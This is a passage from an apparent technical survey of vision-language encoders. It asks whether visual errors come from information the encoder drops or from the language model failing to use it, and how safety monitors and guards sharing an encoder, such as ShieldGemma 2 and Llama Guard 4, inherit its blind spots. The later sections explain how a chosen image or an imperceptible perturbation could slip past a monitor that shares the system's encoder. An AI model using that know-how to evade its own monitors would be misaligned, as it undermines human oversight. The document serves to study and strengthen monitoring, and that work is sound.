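A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why the summary lacks this detail. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 to produce one embedding per image, as CLIP does. The retrained model matched 95.1% of the left/right pairs when the prompt included the question, and none when it did not. CLIP always produces its pooled embedding without a question, so that embedding has to work for every possible question and may leave out details that matter to only a few.

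On MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 failed on 64% of the pairs even with the patch tokens. Some of those errors must arise after the encoder, because LLaMA-3-V, which uses the same frozen encoder, failed on 50.0%. A decoding method that makes LLaVA-1.5 rely more on the image also improved its results, about as much as giving it tokens from more than one encoder did. But the study doesn't show where the remaining errors arise, and it covers only one encoder.

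### Reading grids from the patch tokens

Other researchers have trained probes to test directly what an encoder's output contains. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four leading models of the time seven easy tasks with simple shapes, such as counting how often two lines cross, and the models averaged 58%. For two of the tasks, the researchers also trained probes on the encoders of two small open models, and the probes got at least 99.47% right.

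Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the test more demanding in *Grid2Matrix*. They showed models a square grid of coloured cells and a key such as "white = 0, red = 1, blue = 2", and asked for the grid as rows of numbers. The task needs no knowledge of the world, but the model has to read every cell, so adding cells makes it harder.

On grids with three colours, the open models Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B could not transcribe any 9 by 9 grid without mistakes. On 12 by 12 grids they got about 35% of the cells right, compared with 33% for guessing. Larger closed models did better, but their accuracy also fell as the grids grew. GPT-5.2 transcribed 94.3% of the 12 by 12 grids perfectly but none of the 20 by 20 ones. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed all of the 12 by 12 grids perfectly and 47.3% of the 20 by 20 ones.

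The researchers then trained a small probe on the patch tokens from each of the two open models' encoders, using 8,000 labelled grids. The probes correctly identified at least 99.9% of the cells in 20 by 20 grids and 100% in 32 by 32 grids. The encoders' output therefore contained nearly all the information needed to transcribe grids that the models could not transcribe.

The probes scored perfectly at 32 by 32, but these encoders divide the image into 32 rows of 32 patches, so each patch contained exactly one cell and had only one colour to represent. The full models' scores at that size are also hard to compare with the probes', because the models could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, and a grid of 1,024 numbers separated by commas may not fit. Neither problem affects the comparison at smaller sizes. In a 20 by 20 grid, many cells straddle patches, and the probes still read nearly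 all of them.

Two other results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the language model. Qwen3-VL-32B has the same type of encoder as Qwen3-VL-8B, but it got 62% of the cells right on 12 by 12 grids, compared with about 35% for the 8B model. On 6 by 6 grids, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 70% with three colours to 82% with ten, even though more colours made fine grids harder for the probes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a grid with few colours looks repetitive, so the model loses its place as it writes out the rows.

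### Weak regions inherited from the base encoder

*Grid2Matrix* also contains some of the best evidence that information is lost in the encoder. On very fine grids the probes made mistakes too, and the mistakes clustered in certain parts of the image. These regions stayed in the same positions whatever the grid size or the number of colours, so they seem to be a property of the encoder.

To find out where the weak regions came from, Zhang and colleagues compared the encoders inside the finished models with the versions the developers had started from. Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder began as SigLIP 2, which already had several of the same weak regions. The developers of both models had trained the encoders further as part of the full model, which reduced the weakness without removing it. The table shows the share of cells the probes read correctly.

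| Encoder | 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, original | 95.5% | 75.4% | 57.9% | 47.2% |
| Same encoder in Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.9% | 100% | 72.3% | 54.8% |
| InternViT, original | 100% | 100% | 70.9% | 56.2% |
| Same encoder in InternVL3.5-8B | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 69.3% |

The first row is the most relevant to frozen encoders. A developer who froze the original SigLIP 2 would get patch tokens from which this probe could read only three quarters of the cells at 32 by 32. The researchers suggest that the encoder improved in Qwen3-VL because the model's developers changed how it represents positions and trained it on charts, tables and documents. A developer who freezes the encoder makes neither change.

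A larger encoder was not always better. The 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 encoder in Qwen3-VL-8B had more weak regions than the 300-million-parameter version in the smaller Qwen3-VL models, from which a probe read 81.6% of the cells correctly on 48 by 48 grids. In InternVL3.5, the encoder improved with size, but the full model did not. The 38B version's encoder is about 20 times as large as the 14B version's, and a probe on it read every cell correctly on 48 by 48 grids. On 12 by 12 grids, however, the full 38B model was 40% accurate, compared with 46% for the 14B model.

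### Retraining only the language model

A utilisation failure should be fixable without changing the encoder. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) tested this with pictures of two sets of coloured dots, one a shifted, scaled or rotated copy of the other. A typical question is which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones.

Four open models scored 47% to 52%, about the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 77% to 83%, and untrained people scored 84% to 94% on seven of the eight question types. Probes on several encoders, including those in the open models, identified the direction of the change 83% to 85% of the time. The open models' language components could also do the reasoning. When LLaVA-NeXT, one of the open models, received the dots' coordinates as text instead of a picture, its accuracy at judging whether two sets of dots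 on a line were aligned rose from 47% to 89%.

The researchers then trained small additions to different parts of each open model on 1,000 examples. Training raised accuracy by 25 to 35 percentage points, while the encoder probes' scores changed by less than one point. Additions to only the early and middle layers of the language model gave at least 96% of the benefit of training the whole language model. Additions to only the encoder left accuracy unchanged in three of the four models.

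This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the full model learned to answer correctly from practically the same encoder output. It applies to shifts and changes of scale, which the probes identified 97% to 100% of the time. For rotation, the encoder may be part of the problem, because the probes identified it only 57% to 78% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL still scored 51% after 1,000 examples of rotation alone.

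That seems to contradict Gopinath and colleagues, who recovered rotation accurately from patch tokens. But they trained a separate regression for each scene, whereas the probes in *Sophon* were tested on dot patterns that were not in their training data. The tokens may encode the angle differently in each picture. A language model has to handle any picture, so its task is the harder one of reading the angle from pictures it was not trained on.

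### Estimating the share of each failure

These experiments show that both kinds of failure occur, but not how common each is. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) estimates the share of each for LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose developers trained their own encoder. The questions were about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, and listed the possible answers.

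The probe uses the logit lens. A language model's last step scores possible next words, and the logit lens applies that step to activity at earlier layers. The example below uses a question about a yellow car.

1. Take the visual tokens that cover the car, at every layer of the language model.
2. Use the logit lens to rank all the words in the vocabulary for each token.
3. Measure what share of the words for other colours rank below "yellow", and average this over the car's tokens to get one score per layer.
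4. Feed the scores for all layers to a small classifier, which decides whether there is evidence for "yellow".

A second probe checks whether the model has located the car, and the researchers count the evidence as encoded only if both probes find it. In these models the image comes before the question, and each token can draw only on what precedes it, so the visual tokens contain nothing from the question. Tested against the photographs' labels, the combined probe scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

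The probe detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These percentages estimate the share of each model's errors that are utilisation failures, in which the information was available but the model did not use it. Because the probe produces both false positives and false negatives, the paper also derives bounds on the true share.

Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded. Let *M*(*X*) be 1 if the probe finds the evidence in image *X* and 0 if it does not. The bounds also use two altered versions of each image. In *X*₋ noise partly obscures the object, and in *X*₊ a blurred background makes it stand out. With all probabilities taken over the model's errors,

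1 − P(*M*(*X*) = 0) / P(*M*(*X*₋) = 0) ≤ μ ≤ P(*M*(*X*) = 1) / P(*M*(*X*₊) = 1).

The lower bound matters more than the upper bound, which is not very informative because blurring the background barely changed the probe's results. The evidence is missing in a share 1 − μ of the errors. If the probe finds nothing in those cases at least as often as it does on the noisy images, then it must find nothing in at least (1 − μ) × P(*M*(*X*₋) = 0) of all errors, and rearranging gives the lower bound. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the errors. The reported bound implies that it found nothing in about 69.3% of the noisy versions, since 1 − 0.156 / 0.693 is about 0.775. Under this assumption, at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and at least 61.0% of Qwen's were utilisation failures.

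The assumption is plausible, but nobody can check it directly, and it could be false. Suppose the visual tokens for a banana record that it is a banana but not its colour. The language model's general knowledge could still raise the ranking of "yellow", and the probe would wrongly count that as visual evidence. Noise might make the banana harder to recognise, and the probe would then make this mistake less often on the noisy images than on the originals, which is the opposite of what the assumption requires. Such cases may be rare among the errors, though, because a model that recognised the banana would tend to answer "yellow" correctly.

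Veikherman and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by increasing the language model's attention to the part of the image that contains the object. This fixed 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the rest, a difference that supports the diagnosis. But the method turned about 5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, and it requires someone to mark the object first.

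The estimates apply only to colour, material and shape. The researchers chose these because they can be judged from the object alone, and they note that counting and relations between objects would need a more elaborate probe. Of the nine patterns in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the ten encoders handled colour best and orientation worst, so representation failures could well make up a larger share of errors about which way something faces.

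### Blurring the part of the image that matters

Another approach is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how far this shifted the model's probabilities for the next word. If *p*(*w*) is the probability of word *w* with the original image and *p*′(*w*) its probability with the blurred one, the measure is

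Σ *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*) / *p*′(*w*)),

which is zero if the blur makes no difference. Zhang applied it to six models and three sets of questions, including MMVP. Depending on the model and the set, the measure was below 0.05 for between 40% and 97% of the questions.

Zhang tested whether the encoders had registered the blur, using 83 examples on which Qwen3-VL's output had barely moved. Probes on each of the six models' encoders could tell the blurred images from the originals with 0.72 to 0.79 accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5. The blur changed the models' preferred answer in only 2% to 11% of cases. On examples where the output did move, the probes were more accurate, at 0.86 to 0.91, and the answers changed more often.

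So information about the image reached the encoder's output without affecting the answer. This is weaker evidence of utilisation failures than it may seem, for three reasons. First, Zhang chose the examples because one model's output had hardly changed on them, so a low rate of changed answers is unsurprising, at least for that model. Second, the probe detected blur, not the detail the question asked about, and encoders register many such traces of image processing. Third, an unchanged answer is often correct, because blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change which animal it shows. In one set of questions, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL answered only 10.5% incorrectly among the fifth where it was least sensitive.

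The models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. Zhang attributes this to developers training the encoders in similar ways. The questions themselves could also explain it, since a model can answer some of them from the wording or the rest of the picture.

### What a probe can show

Much of the case for utilisation failures rests on probes, and a successful probe shows only that someone who knows what to look for can read the information. The probes in *Grid2Matrix* were trained only to name the colour of a cell, using thousands of labelled grids. The full models had to follow a written instruction, without examples, and write out the cells in order. Part of the performance gap may therefore come from the probes' extra training. The training experiments in *Sophon* avoid this problem by training the language model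 too.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. A second paper, *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026), applied the logit lens to three models' wrong answers to questions about whether an object was in a picture. In 68% to 91% of the errors, the right answer was the top-ranked word at some middle layer, which looks like strong evidence that the models had the answer but failed to give it.

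But the middle layers nearly always favoured "yes". They favoured the right answer at least 95% of the time when a model had wrongly answered "no", but less than 5% of the time when it had wrongly answered "yes". Layers that favour "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce the same pattern, so the result may reflect a default answer rather than visual evidence.

A model's activity may contain real evidence that plays no part in its answer. To test for this, Zhang took examples the model had answered wrongly and replaced their middle-layer activity with activity from an example it had answered correctly. This corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL, and at most one of 50 in InternVL3 at any one layer and position. Zhang concludes that the middle-layer signal does not drive the answer. But the replacement was unlikely to correct errors even if the signal does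 drive the answer, because it always came from an example with the opposite right answer. On a yes-or-no question, the model's correct answer to that example was the same as its wrong answer to the original one.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it. Veikherman and colleagues tried several probes on LLaVA-1.6, including two that read words from the visual tokens. For shape, their own method scored 0.91 and the other scored 0.64. Someone who had used only the other method might have concluded that the model barely encodes shape.

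Whether an error counts as lost information or a utilisation failure therefore depends on how powerful a reader one allows. If any possible reader counts, even the slightest difference between two inputs is enough, as Cakiroglu and colleagues proved. Almost every error would then be a utilisation failure. A more useful standard is whether a language model can learn to use the information with a realistic amount of training. CLIP's patch tokens meet this standard for left and right, since LLaVA-1.5 learned to tell them apart with the encoder frozen. Nobody has yet shown the same for the rotation of unfamiliar patterns.

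## How a monitor inherits the blind spots of an encoder it shares

If an encoder drops a detail, neither the language model that uses it nor a monitor that reads only the same encoder's output can recover that detail. The monitor may therefore lack evidence on exactly the inputs where the system goes wrong.

### The exact argument

Let *E* be an encoder and *m* a monitor that receives only the encoder's output and returns a verdict. If two images *x* and *x*′ have the same encoding, so that *E*(*x*) = *E*(*x*′), then

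*m*(*E*(*x*)) = *m*(*E*(*x*′)).

When the encoder gives two images the same encoding, the monitor receives the same input for both. If it should flag one image and pass the other, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, and a larger monitor or more training would not help. Choosing at random would not help either, because a monitor that flags this encoding with probability *p* is right with probability *p* on the image it should flag and 1 − *p* on the other, which averages to one half.

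The toy encoder turned both (5, 4, 3) and (7, 2, 5) into (9, 7). Suppose a monitor has to flag every image whose middle pixel is below 3. It should pass the first image and flag the second, but it receives (9, 7) for both. Eight images share that output, and three of them have a middle pixel below 3. If all eight are equally common, the monitor makes the fewest errors by passing them all, and it is still wrong three times in eight. It could apply a rule about the sum of the first two pixels without error, since the encoder outputs that sum.

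A monitor that checks answers also receives the system's answer, but this doesn't help it distinguish images that the shared encoder represents identically. If the encoder gives a left-facing dog and a right-facing dog identical patch tokens, the system answers "left" both times. The monitor's whole input is then the same for both photographs, so it must approve both answers or reject both, and one of its verdicts is wrong either way. If it rejects both, it raises a false alarm about the correct answer. If it approves both, it misses the error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this second outcome, where two checkers accept the same false claim, false agreement.

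A monitor with a different encoder also has blind spots, but they usually matter less for checking answers, because the system it checks may well be right on the inputs that fall in them, leaving no error to miss.

### When two encodings are close but not equal

For encodings *z* and *z*′ that are merely close, and a monitor that outputs a score, the corresponding statement is

|*m*(*z*) − *m*(*z*′)| ≤ *L* ‖*z* − *z*′‖.

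The number *L*, called a Lipschitz constant, is the most the score can change per unit of distance between two encodings. If the monitor's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoding, *L* is the length of the vector of weights.

CLIP-blind pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.95. Scaled to length 1, their embeddings are less than √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, apart, so a monitor with *L* = 1 can give the two images scores that differ by at most 0.32. To score one image at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, a monitor would need an *L* of at least 1.9. That is not very high, so the bound doesn't prove that a monitor must fail on CLIP-blind pairs. At a similarity of 0.9999, the same difference in scores would require an *L* of about 42. A monitor that sensitive may also react strongly to small, irrelevant changes in the encoding, such as those from compression.

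An encoder's sensitivity to a change is also useless to a monitor unless the difference between the encodings is related to the property the monitor needs. Brightening the last pixel of (7, 2, 5) gives (7, 2, 6), which changes the toy encoder's output from (9, 7) to (9, 8). A monitor can easily distinguish these two encodings, but (5, 4, 4) also gives (9, 8), so the monitor can't tell from the change whether the middle pixel is below 3.

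### What else the monitor can read

The exact argument assumes that the monitor receives only the shared output, but many monitors receive more. A monitor that reads patch tokens can use details that the pooled embedding lacks, as LLaVA-1.5 did when it learned to tell left from right. An earlier layer of the encoder may contain even more detail. The choice of layer can determine whether a monitor works at all. *CANDOR* (2026) describes an experiment in which Muthyala and colleagues trained simple classifiers on frozen features of chest X-rays. When the input was the class token, a single list of numbers that represents the whole image, the classifiers detected small artificial changes no better than chance. A more powerful classifier might have detected the changes from the same token, but many monitors are as simple as the classifiers in the experiment.

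A monitor can also get evidence that doesn't depend on the encoder from text, such as a user's question that describes what is in the photograph, or from logs of a system's actions. *ActProbe* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that reads only movement commands, not images or internal activity. This monitor has no visual blind spots of its own, but it can detect a visual mistake only if the mistake leads to unusual movements. For example, a robot reaching for the wrong cup may move just as it would towards the right one.

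The argument also assumes that the two encoders are identical, and fine-tuning can change that. According to Schechter Vera and colleagues, experiments on whether to freeze the encoder in a vision-language model have given mixed results, so some developers freeze it and others don't. Once the weights differ, two images with the same encoding in the system may have different encodings in the monitor, though those encodings may still be close. For instance, the weak regions that *Grid2Matrix* found in SigLIP 2 partly remained after the developers of Qwen3-VL trained the encoder further.

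Finally, the argument covers only representation failures. After a utilisation failure, the evidence is still in the encoder's output, so a monitor that reads the same output can catch the error. If utilisation failures are as common across models as Veikherman and colleagues estimated for two of them, a monitor on a shared encoder could catch most of the system's visual mistakes. But it would have to use the evidence better than the system did, and a monitor built from the same language model may miss the same evidence.

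Models can also fail together without sharing an encoder. Zhang found 11 questions on which three separately trained models with different encoders confidently gave the same wrong answer and hardly reacted when the relevant part of the image changed. Zhang selected these questions because all three models failed on them, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

### Degrees of sharing

The table ranks five kinds of monitor, starting with the one that shares most with the system.

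| Monitor | What it shares with the system | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on the system's own activity | The encoder and every later layer up to the one it reads | The exact argument applies |
| A guard fine-tuned from the same base model | The encoder, if it stayed frozen, and the language model's starting weights | The exact argument applies to the image input if the encoder and image processing are unchanged |
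| A guard with a different encoder trained in the same way | The training task, and often similar data | Similar omissions are likely but not certain |
| A guard with an unrelated encoder | Perhaps some training images | Blind spots may still overlap |
| A person viewing the original image | No part of the model | The person can see what the encoder missed, but not invisible changes |

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a monitor of the first kind for robots. It uses a probe, a weighted sum of the robot model's internal activity, to estimate how far a task has progressed, and raises an alarm when progress differs from what is expected. The monitor needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activity, and training the probe requires only successful demonstrations. But if the encoder does not represent that the gripper is empty, the probe has to rely on other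 clues.

The best evidence for the third row is that encoders trained on captions failed on most of the pairs that CLIP confused. Some invariances are peculiar to a single model, which is a reason to expect less overlap between the blind spots of unrelated encoders. A human reviewer is independent of the encoder only when viewing the original image. If the reviewing software displays the shrunken copy that the encoder received, the reviewer can't see the detail lost in resizing either.

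The ranking does not show which monitor works best, because a poor monitor with an unrelated encoder may miss more errors than a good probe. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares several monitors for robot policies, which are models that turn camera images into movements. Its own visual detector reads the images through a frozen DINOv2 encoder, while an existing monitor called SAFE reads the policy's internal activity. Scores range from 0 to 1, rewarding early detection and penalising false alarms. With a policy called OpenVLA, the visual detector scored 0.671, against 0.622 for the better version of SAFE. With another policy, π₀, SAFE was slightly ahead, at 0.758 against 0.750. The monitors also differed in design and training, and OpenVLA's own encoder includes a version of DINOv2, so these results do not isolate the effect of sharing an encoder.

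### ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4

Google and Meta both offer guards built from their own general models. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes how Google made its guard of the same name by fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. It takes an image and a written policy, such as a ban on violent content, and outputs the probability that the image violates the policy. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* recommends using it to filter images going into a vision-language model or coming out of an image generator.

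The 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 use the same SigLIP encoder, which Google kept frozen while training them, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). If Google also froze the encoder while fine-tuning ShieldGemma 2, the guard has exactly the same encoder as all three models. Neither the paper's account of the fine-tuning nor the model card specifies whether it did. On Google's own test images, fine-tuning raised the F1 score from 84.2% to 93.7% for dangerous content and from 80.1% to 85.0% for violence. These gains don't show whether the encoder changed, because training only the language model could have produced them, as it did for the dot patterns in *Sophon*.

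ShieldGemma 2 and the model it protects may pick up different details from the same image, even if their encoders are identical. Gemma 3 shrinks or stretches every image to 896 by 896 pixels, which can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. To reduce this problem, developers can turn on a feature that cuts the image into several crops and encodes each one at full size. If they turn it on only for the main model, that model may be able to read small text that the guard cannot.

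A blind spot in an input filter can be more dangerous when the model does not share it. Suppose an image contains a harmful instruction in tiny print. If neither the filter nor the model can read it, the filter misses it but the model cannot follow it. The harm comes when only the model can read it. However, if the filter is meant to keep violent pictures from people, any blind spot matters, whatever the model can see. A monitor that checks the model's answers, by contrast, is least useful when it misses the same evidence as the model.

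Newer Google models may use a different encoder from the guard's. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists encoders with 150 million and 550 million parameters, whereas Gemma 3's has 400 million. A developer who uses ShieldGemma 2 with Gemma 4 therefore has two different encoders, even though both models come from Google.

ShieldGemma 2 could also have inherited blind spots from its training labels. Google used a different model, Gemini 2 Flash, to label the training images as safe or unsafe. If Gemini consistently missed some visual detail, ShieldGemma 2 would have learned from the labels to ignore it too, even if its own encoder registered it.

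According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 has the same vision encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, the models it is designed to protect. Meta also advises developers to give the guard images at the same resolution and aspect ratio as those they give the main model. But the page does not describe how Meta turned Scout into the guard, so the encoder may have stayed frozen, or it may share only the design and starting weights.

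Llama Guard 4 reads the conversation along with the image, so it can flag a dangerous request from the wording alone, but the wording cannot help it distinguish two images that arrive with the same text. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports that it has an average F1 of 38.76% for detecting harmful prompts that include images, about half the score of a guard based on Qwen2.5-VL. This low score is weak evidence about the encoder, because three of the five test sets consist of images without text, and Meta warns that the guard is not designed to classify images on their own.

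None of these documents reports how often the guard and the model it protects fail on the same images. Meta built Llama Guard 4 with the same encoder as Llama 4, but only a test can show whether the two share failures.

### Accidents and manipulation

A blind spot that rarely causes trouble by accident can still be easy to exploit. Suppose one in 10,000 of the images the toy encoder receives is striped, like (7, 2, 5), and the rest are smooth, like (5, 4, 3). A monitor that treats every (9, 7) as a smooth image will almost always be right. But someone who wants to get a dark middle pixel past the monitor can send (7, 2, 5), which the monitor will always pass.

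An average error rate describes inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If a monitor catches all of 10,000 randomly chosen harmful images, its developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3 in 10,000 images drawn the same way. The test doesn't show how often the monitor would miss images that someone chose because they were likely to get through.

The same problem affects the argument for using two checkers. If each misses 1% of harmful images and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one harmful image in 10,000. That calculation doesn't apply when a person picks the image. If both checkers also depend on the same encoder, a single weakness in it may defeat both.

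*ShieldGemma 2* acknowledges that researchers have shown people can deliberately use images to mislead multimodal models. Google trained the guard on what it calls adversarial images, which raised F1 by two to three percentage points for dangerous and violent content. It generated those images from descriptions that an earlier ShieldGemma model had misjudged. They help train the guard on borderline content, but Google did not select them to exploit weaknesses in the image encoder.

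### When one invisible change affects both

Over-sensitivity can also cause a system and its monitor to fail together. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog in a way that people can't see but that moves its encoding close to that of a typical cat. The system answers "cat". A monitor that uses the same encoder receives the same cat-like encoding, so it approves the answer, even though a person would still see a dog.

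If the altered dog has exactly the same encoding as a real photograph of a cat, the exact argument applies, and the monitor has to treat the two alike. If the encoding changes but doesn't match that of another image, the system and the monitor may react differently. When a monitor's score is a weighted sum of the encoding's components, with weights *w*, a shift from *z* to *z*′ changes the score by *w*·(*z*′ − *z*). The score stays the same if the shift is at right angles to *w*, even if the shift is large enough to change the system's answer. The attack on PaliGemma's encoder suggests that shifts in an encoding can have a large effect on whatever uses it, but Belousov and colleagues measured the model's answers, not a monitor's verdicts.

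Accidental changes to an image can also affect both the system and its monitor. If their shared encoder is sensitive to compression, saving a photograph again may shift the encoding that both receive. A monitor could in principle learn to recognise this shift because it appears in the encoding, unlike a change to which the encoder is completely blind.

### Experiments on shared encoders

A search found no experiment that varies only whether a monitor shares the system's encoder, though one may exist. The available studies test parts of the question.

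*SafetyPairs* (2025) presents pairs of generated images that differ in a feature that decides whether the image is safe. A guard based on LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its encoder, made mistakes more often on pairs to which the same CLIP encoder gave more similar embeddings. The guard may have inherited CLIP's blind spots, but the most similar pairs could also differ in ways that are hard for any model to notice. Telling these explanations apart would require testing a guard with another encoder.

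Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, come closest to isolating the encoder. They trained small networks, called heads, on top of frozen encoders to outline structures in medical images, such as polyps and brain tumours. They scored each predicted outline by its overlap with the correct one, then calculated how strongly these scores were correlated between pairs of models. A high correlation means the two models did well and badly on the same images. The table shows the range of average correlations across five tasks and 17 encoders.

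| Pair of models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two heads on the same frozen encoder | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Heads on different encoders from the same family | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Heads on encoders from different families | 0.19 to 0.65 |

The order is what we would expect from the ranking of monitors. Some images are harder than others, but adjusting for difficulty in a smaller set of 11 encoders did not remove the gap between shared and different encoders. Heads on the same encoder also tended to make their errors in the same parts of an image.

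The figures probably overstate how closely a system and its monitor would fail together. The heads on each encoder had the same simple design, task and training images, and differed only in the random numbers used during training. Such heads tend to end up almost identical, so a correlation near 1 is expected. A monitor usually has a different task and different training from the system it monitors. The encoders also differed in more than their weights, for example in their design and how they processed images.

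The researchers also let the encoders change during training, which is relevant to guards fine-tuned from a shared base. For one structure in the eye, the optic cup, the average correlation between models with different encoders rose from 0.31 to 0.66. It stayed at 0.87 between models that started from the same encoder or from two closely related versions of DINOv2. Fine-tuning therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups, but it did not make the models with a shared origin more independent. However, all the models learned from the same images, whereas a guard and its base model would not.

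An older experiment gave a different result. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, trained pairs of models to look at a photograph of a face, one to detect earrings and the other to detect a necklace. Having two separate tasks makes this more like a system and a monitor. The researchers measured shared failure as

P(both models fail) / (P(first model fails) × P(second model fails)),

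which equals 1 if the failures are unrelated and is higher if the models tend to fail on the same faces. They expected the most shared failure from two simple classifiers on one frozen CLIP encoder, less after fine-tuning CLIP separately for each task, and the least from two models trained from scratch.

The classifiers on the frozen encoder shared more failures than the fine-tuned models, but the models trained from scratch, which had no common encoder, shared the most. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models picked up the same quirks of the face collection because it was their only training data, and that CLIP's much broader training protected the others. Replacing a shared encoder with a separate one may therefore not help if both models learn from the same narrow data.

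Such measurements also depend on how often unrelated models are expected to fail together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated excess agreement between models can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. The ratio used by Bommasani and colleagues treats every photograph as equally difficult. If hair covers both the ears and the neck in some photographs, two models with nothing in common would still fail on the same faces, and the ratio would rise above 1.

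## How often two models make the same mistake

Two checkers can accept the same false claim even if they share no components, perhaps because the claim is a popular myth or because the question is hard. To attribute shared errors to a shared encoder, researchers would have to show that checkers with the same encoder make the same mistakes more often than checkers with no components in common. Most measurements of this baseline rate come from language models that judge text.

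### The formula for false agreement

Gorbett and colleagues define the false-agreement rate, FA, as the share of false claims that both checkers accept:

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checkers' error rates, the share of false claims each accepts. The correlation ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated, positive if the errors fall on the same claims more often than expected by chance, and negative if less often. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the change due to correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two checkers, including checkers of images.

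Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and a better one accepts 5%. The table shows what happens with 10,000 false claims.

| Correlation | False agreement | False claims both accept | Share of the better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 50 | 90% |
| 0.28 | 2.3% | 233 | 53% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 500 | 0% |

The better checker accepts 500 of the false claims. If the two checkers' errors are unrelated, the weaker checker rejects 450 of those 500, and the disagreement alerts the developer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.28, the weaker checker rejects only 267. The checkers can't both accept more than 5% of the false claims, because the better checker accepts only 5%. The correlation can't reach 1, because two checkers with different error rates can't make exactly the same errors.

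Two models falsely agree less often when their errors are rarer or less correlated. Starting from the middle row, halving the correlation lowers false agreement to 1.4%, and halving both error rates lowers it to 1.1%.

How much a person should trust the checkers' agreement also depends on how common false claims are. Suppose that, in the middle case, both checkers accept the same 90% of true claims. If one claim in ten is false, about 0.3% of the claims they both accept are false. If half the claims are false, the figure is 2.5%.

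### Models' answers compared with probes

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities in 15 open-weight language models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and statements about film reviews.

The researchers made two kinds of checker from each model. One was the model's own answer, based on the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The other was a probe trained on labelled claims to read the activity at the model's last layer. With the usual cutoff of 50%, answers from pairs of models had a false-agreement rate of 30.2%, largely because the models tended to answer yes. To compare answers and probes more fairly, the researchers moved each model's cutoff so that it accepted as many claims as its probe did.

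| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Average correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers, and a second type, logistic regression probes, had clearly more correlated errors. When two probes judged the same claims, their disagreements revealed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

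The improvement also varied between datasets. Probes reduced false agreement on common misconceptions from 21.0% to 10.2% but made no difference on simple facts.

The comparison favours the probes on accuracy, because they learned from labelled claims and the models answered without that training. It may also exaggerate the correlation between probes, since both probes in a pair learned from the same claims. When the researchers trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.043 for the logistic probes and did not fall for the others, while false agreement hardly changed.

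Other evidence suggests that shared training data can make models more likely to make the same mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues trained small models to predict facts about people from credit and census records. Models trained on the same records usually failed on the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source.

### Pairing different model families

Taking two checkers from different model families, such as Llama and Qwen, can make them more independent. Gorbett and colleagues found that this reduced the average correlation between probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

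The effect is small because, under the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and changing families removes only part of that half. Two of the five families also contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, which raised the error rate of pairs from different families. Without those two models, the part due to correlation was 4.9% within families and 3.8% across them, while the part expected by chance was about 5% in both cases.

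False agreement varied far more than this between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing a second checker would therefore learn more by testing particular pairs than by looking at who made the models. With image models, changing families could help more, because a model from a new family may also use a different encoder.

### Finding shared errors without labels

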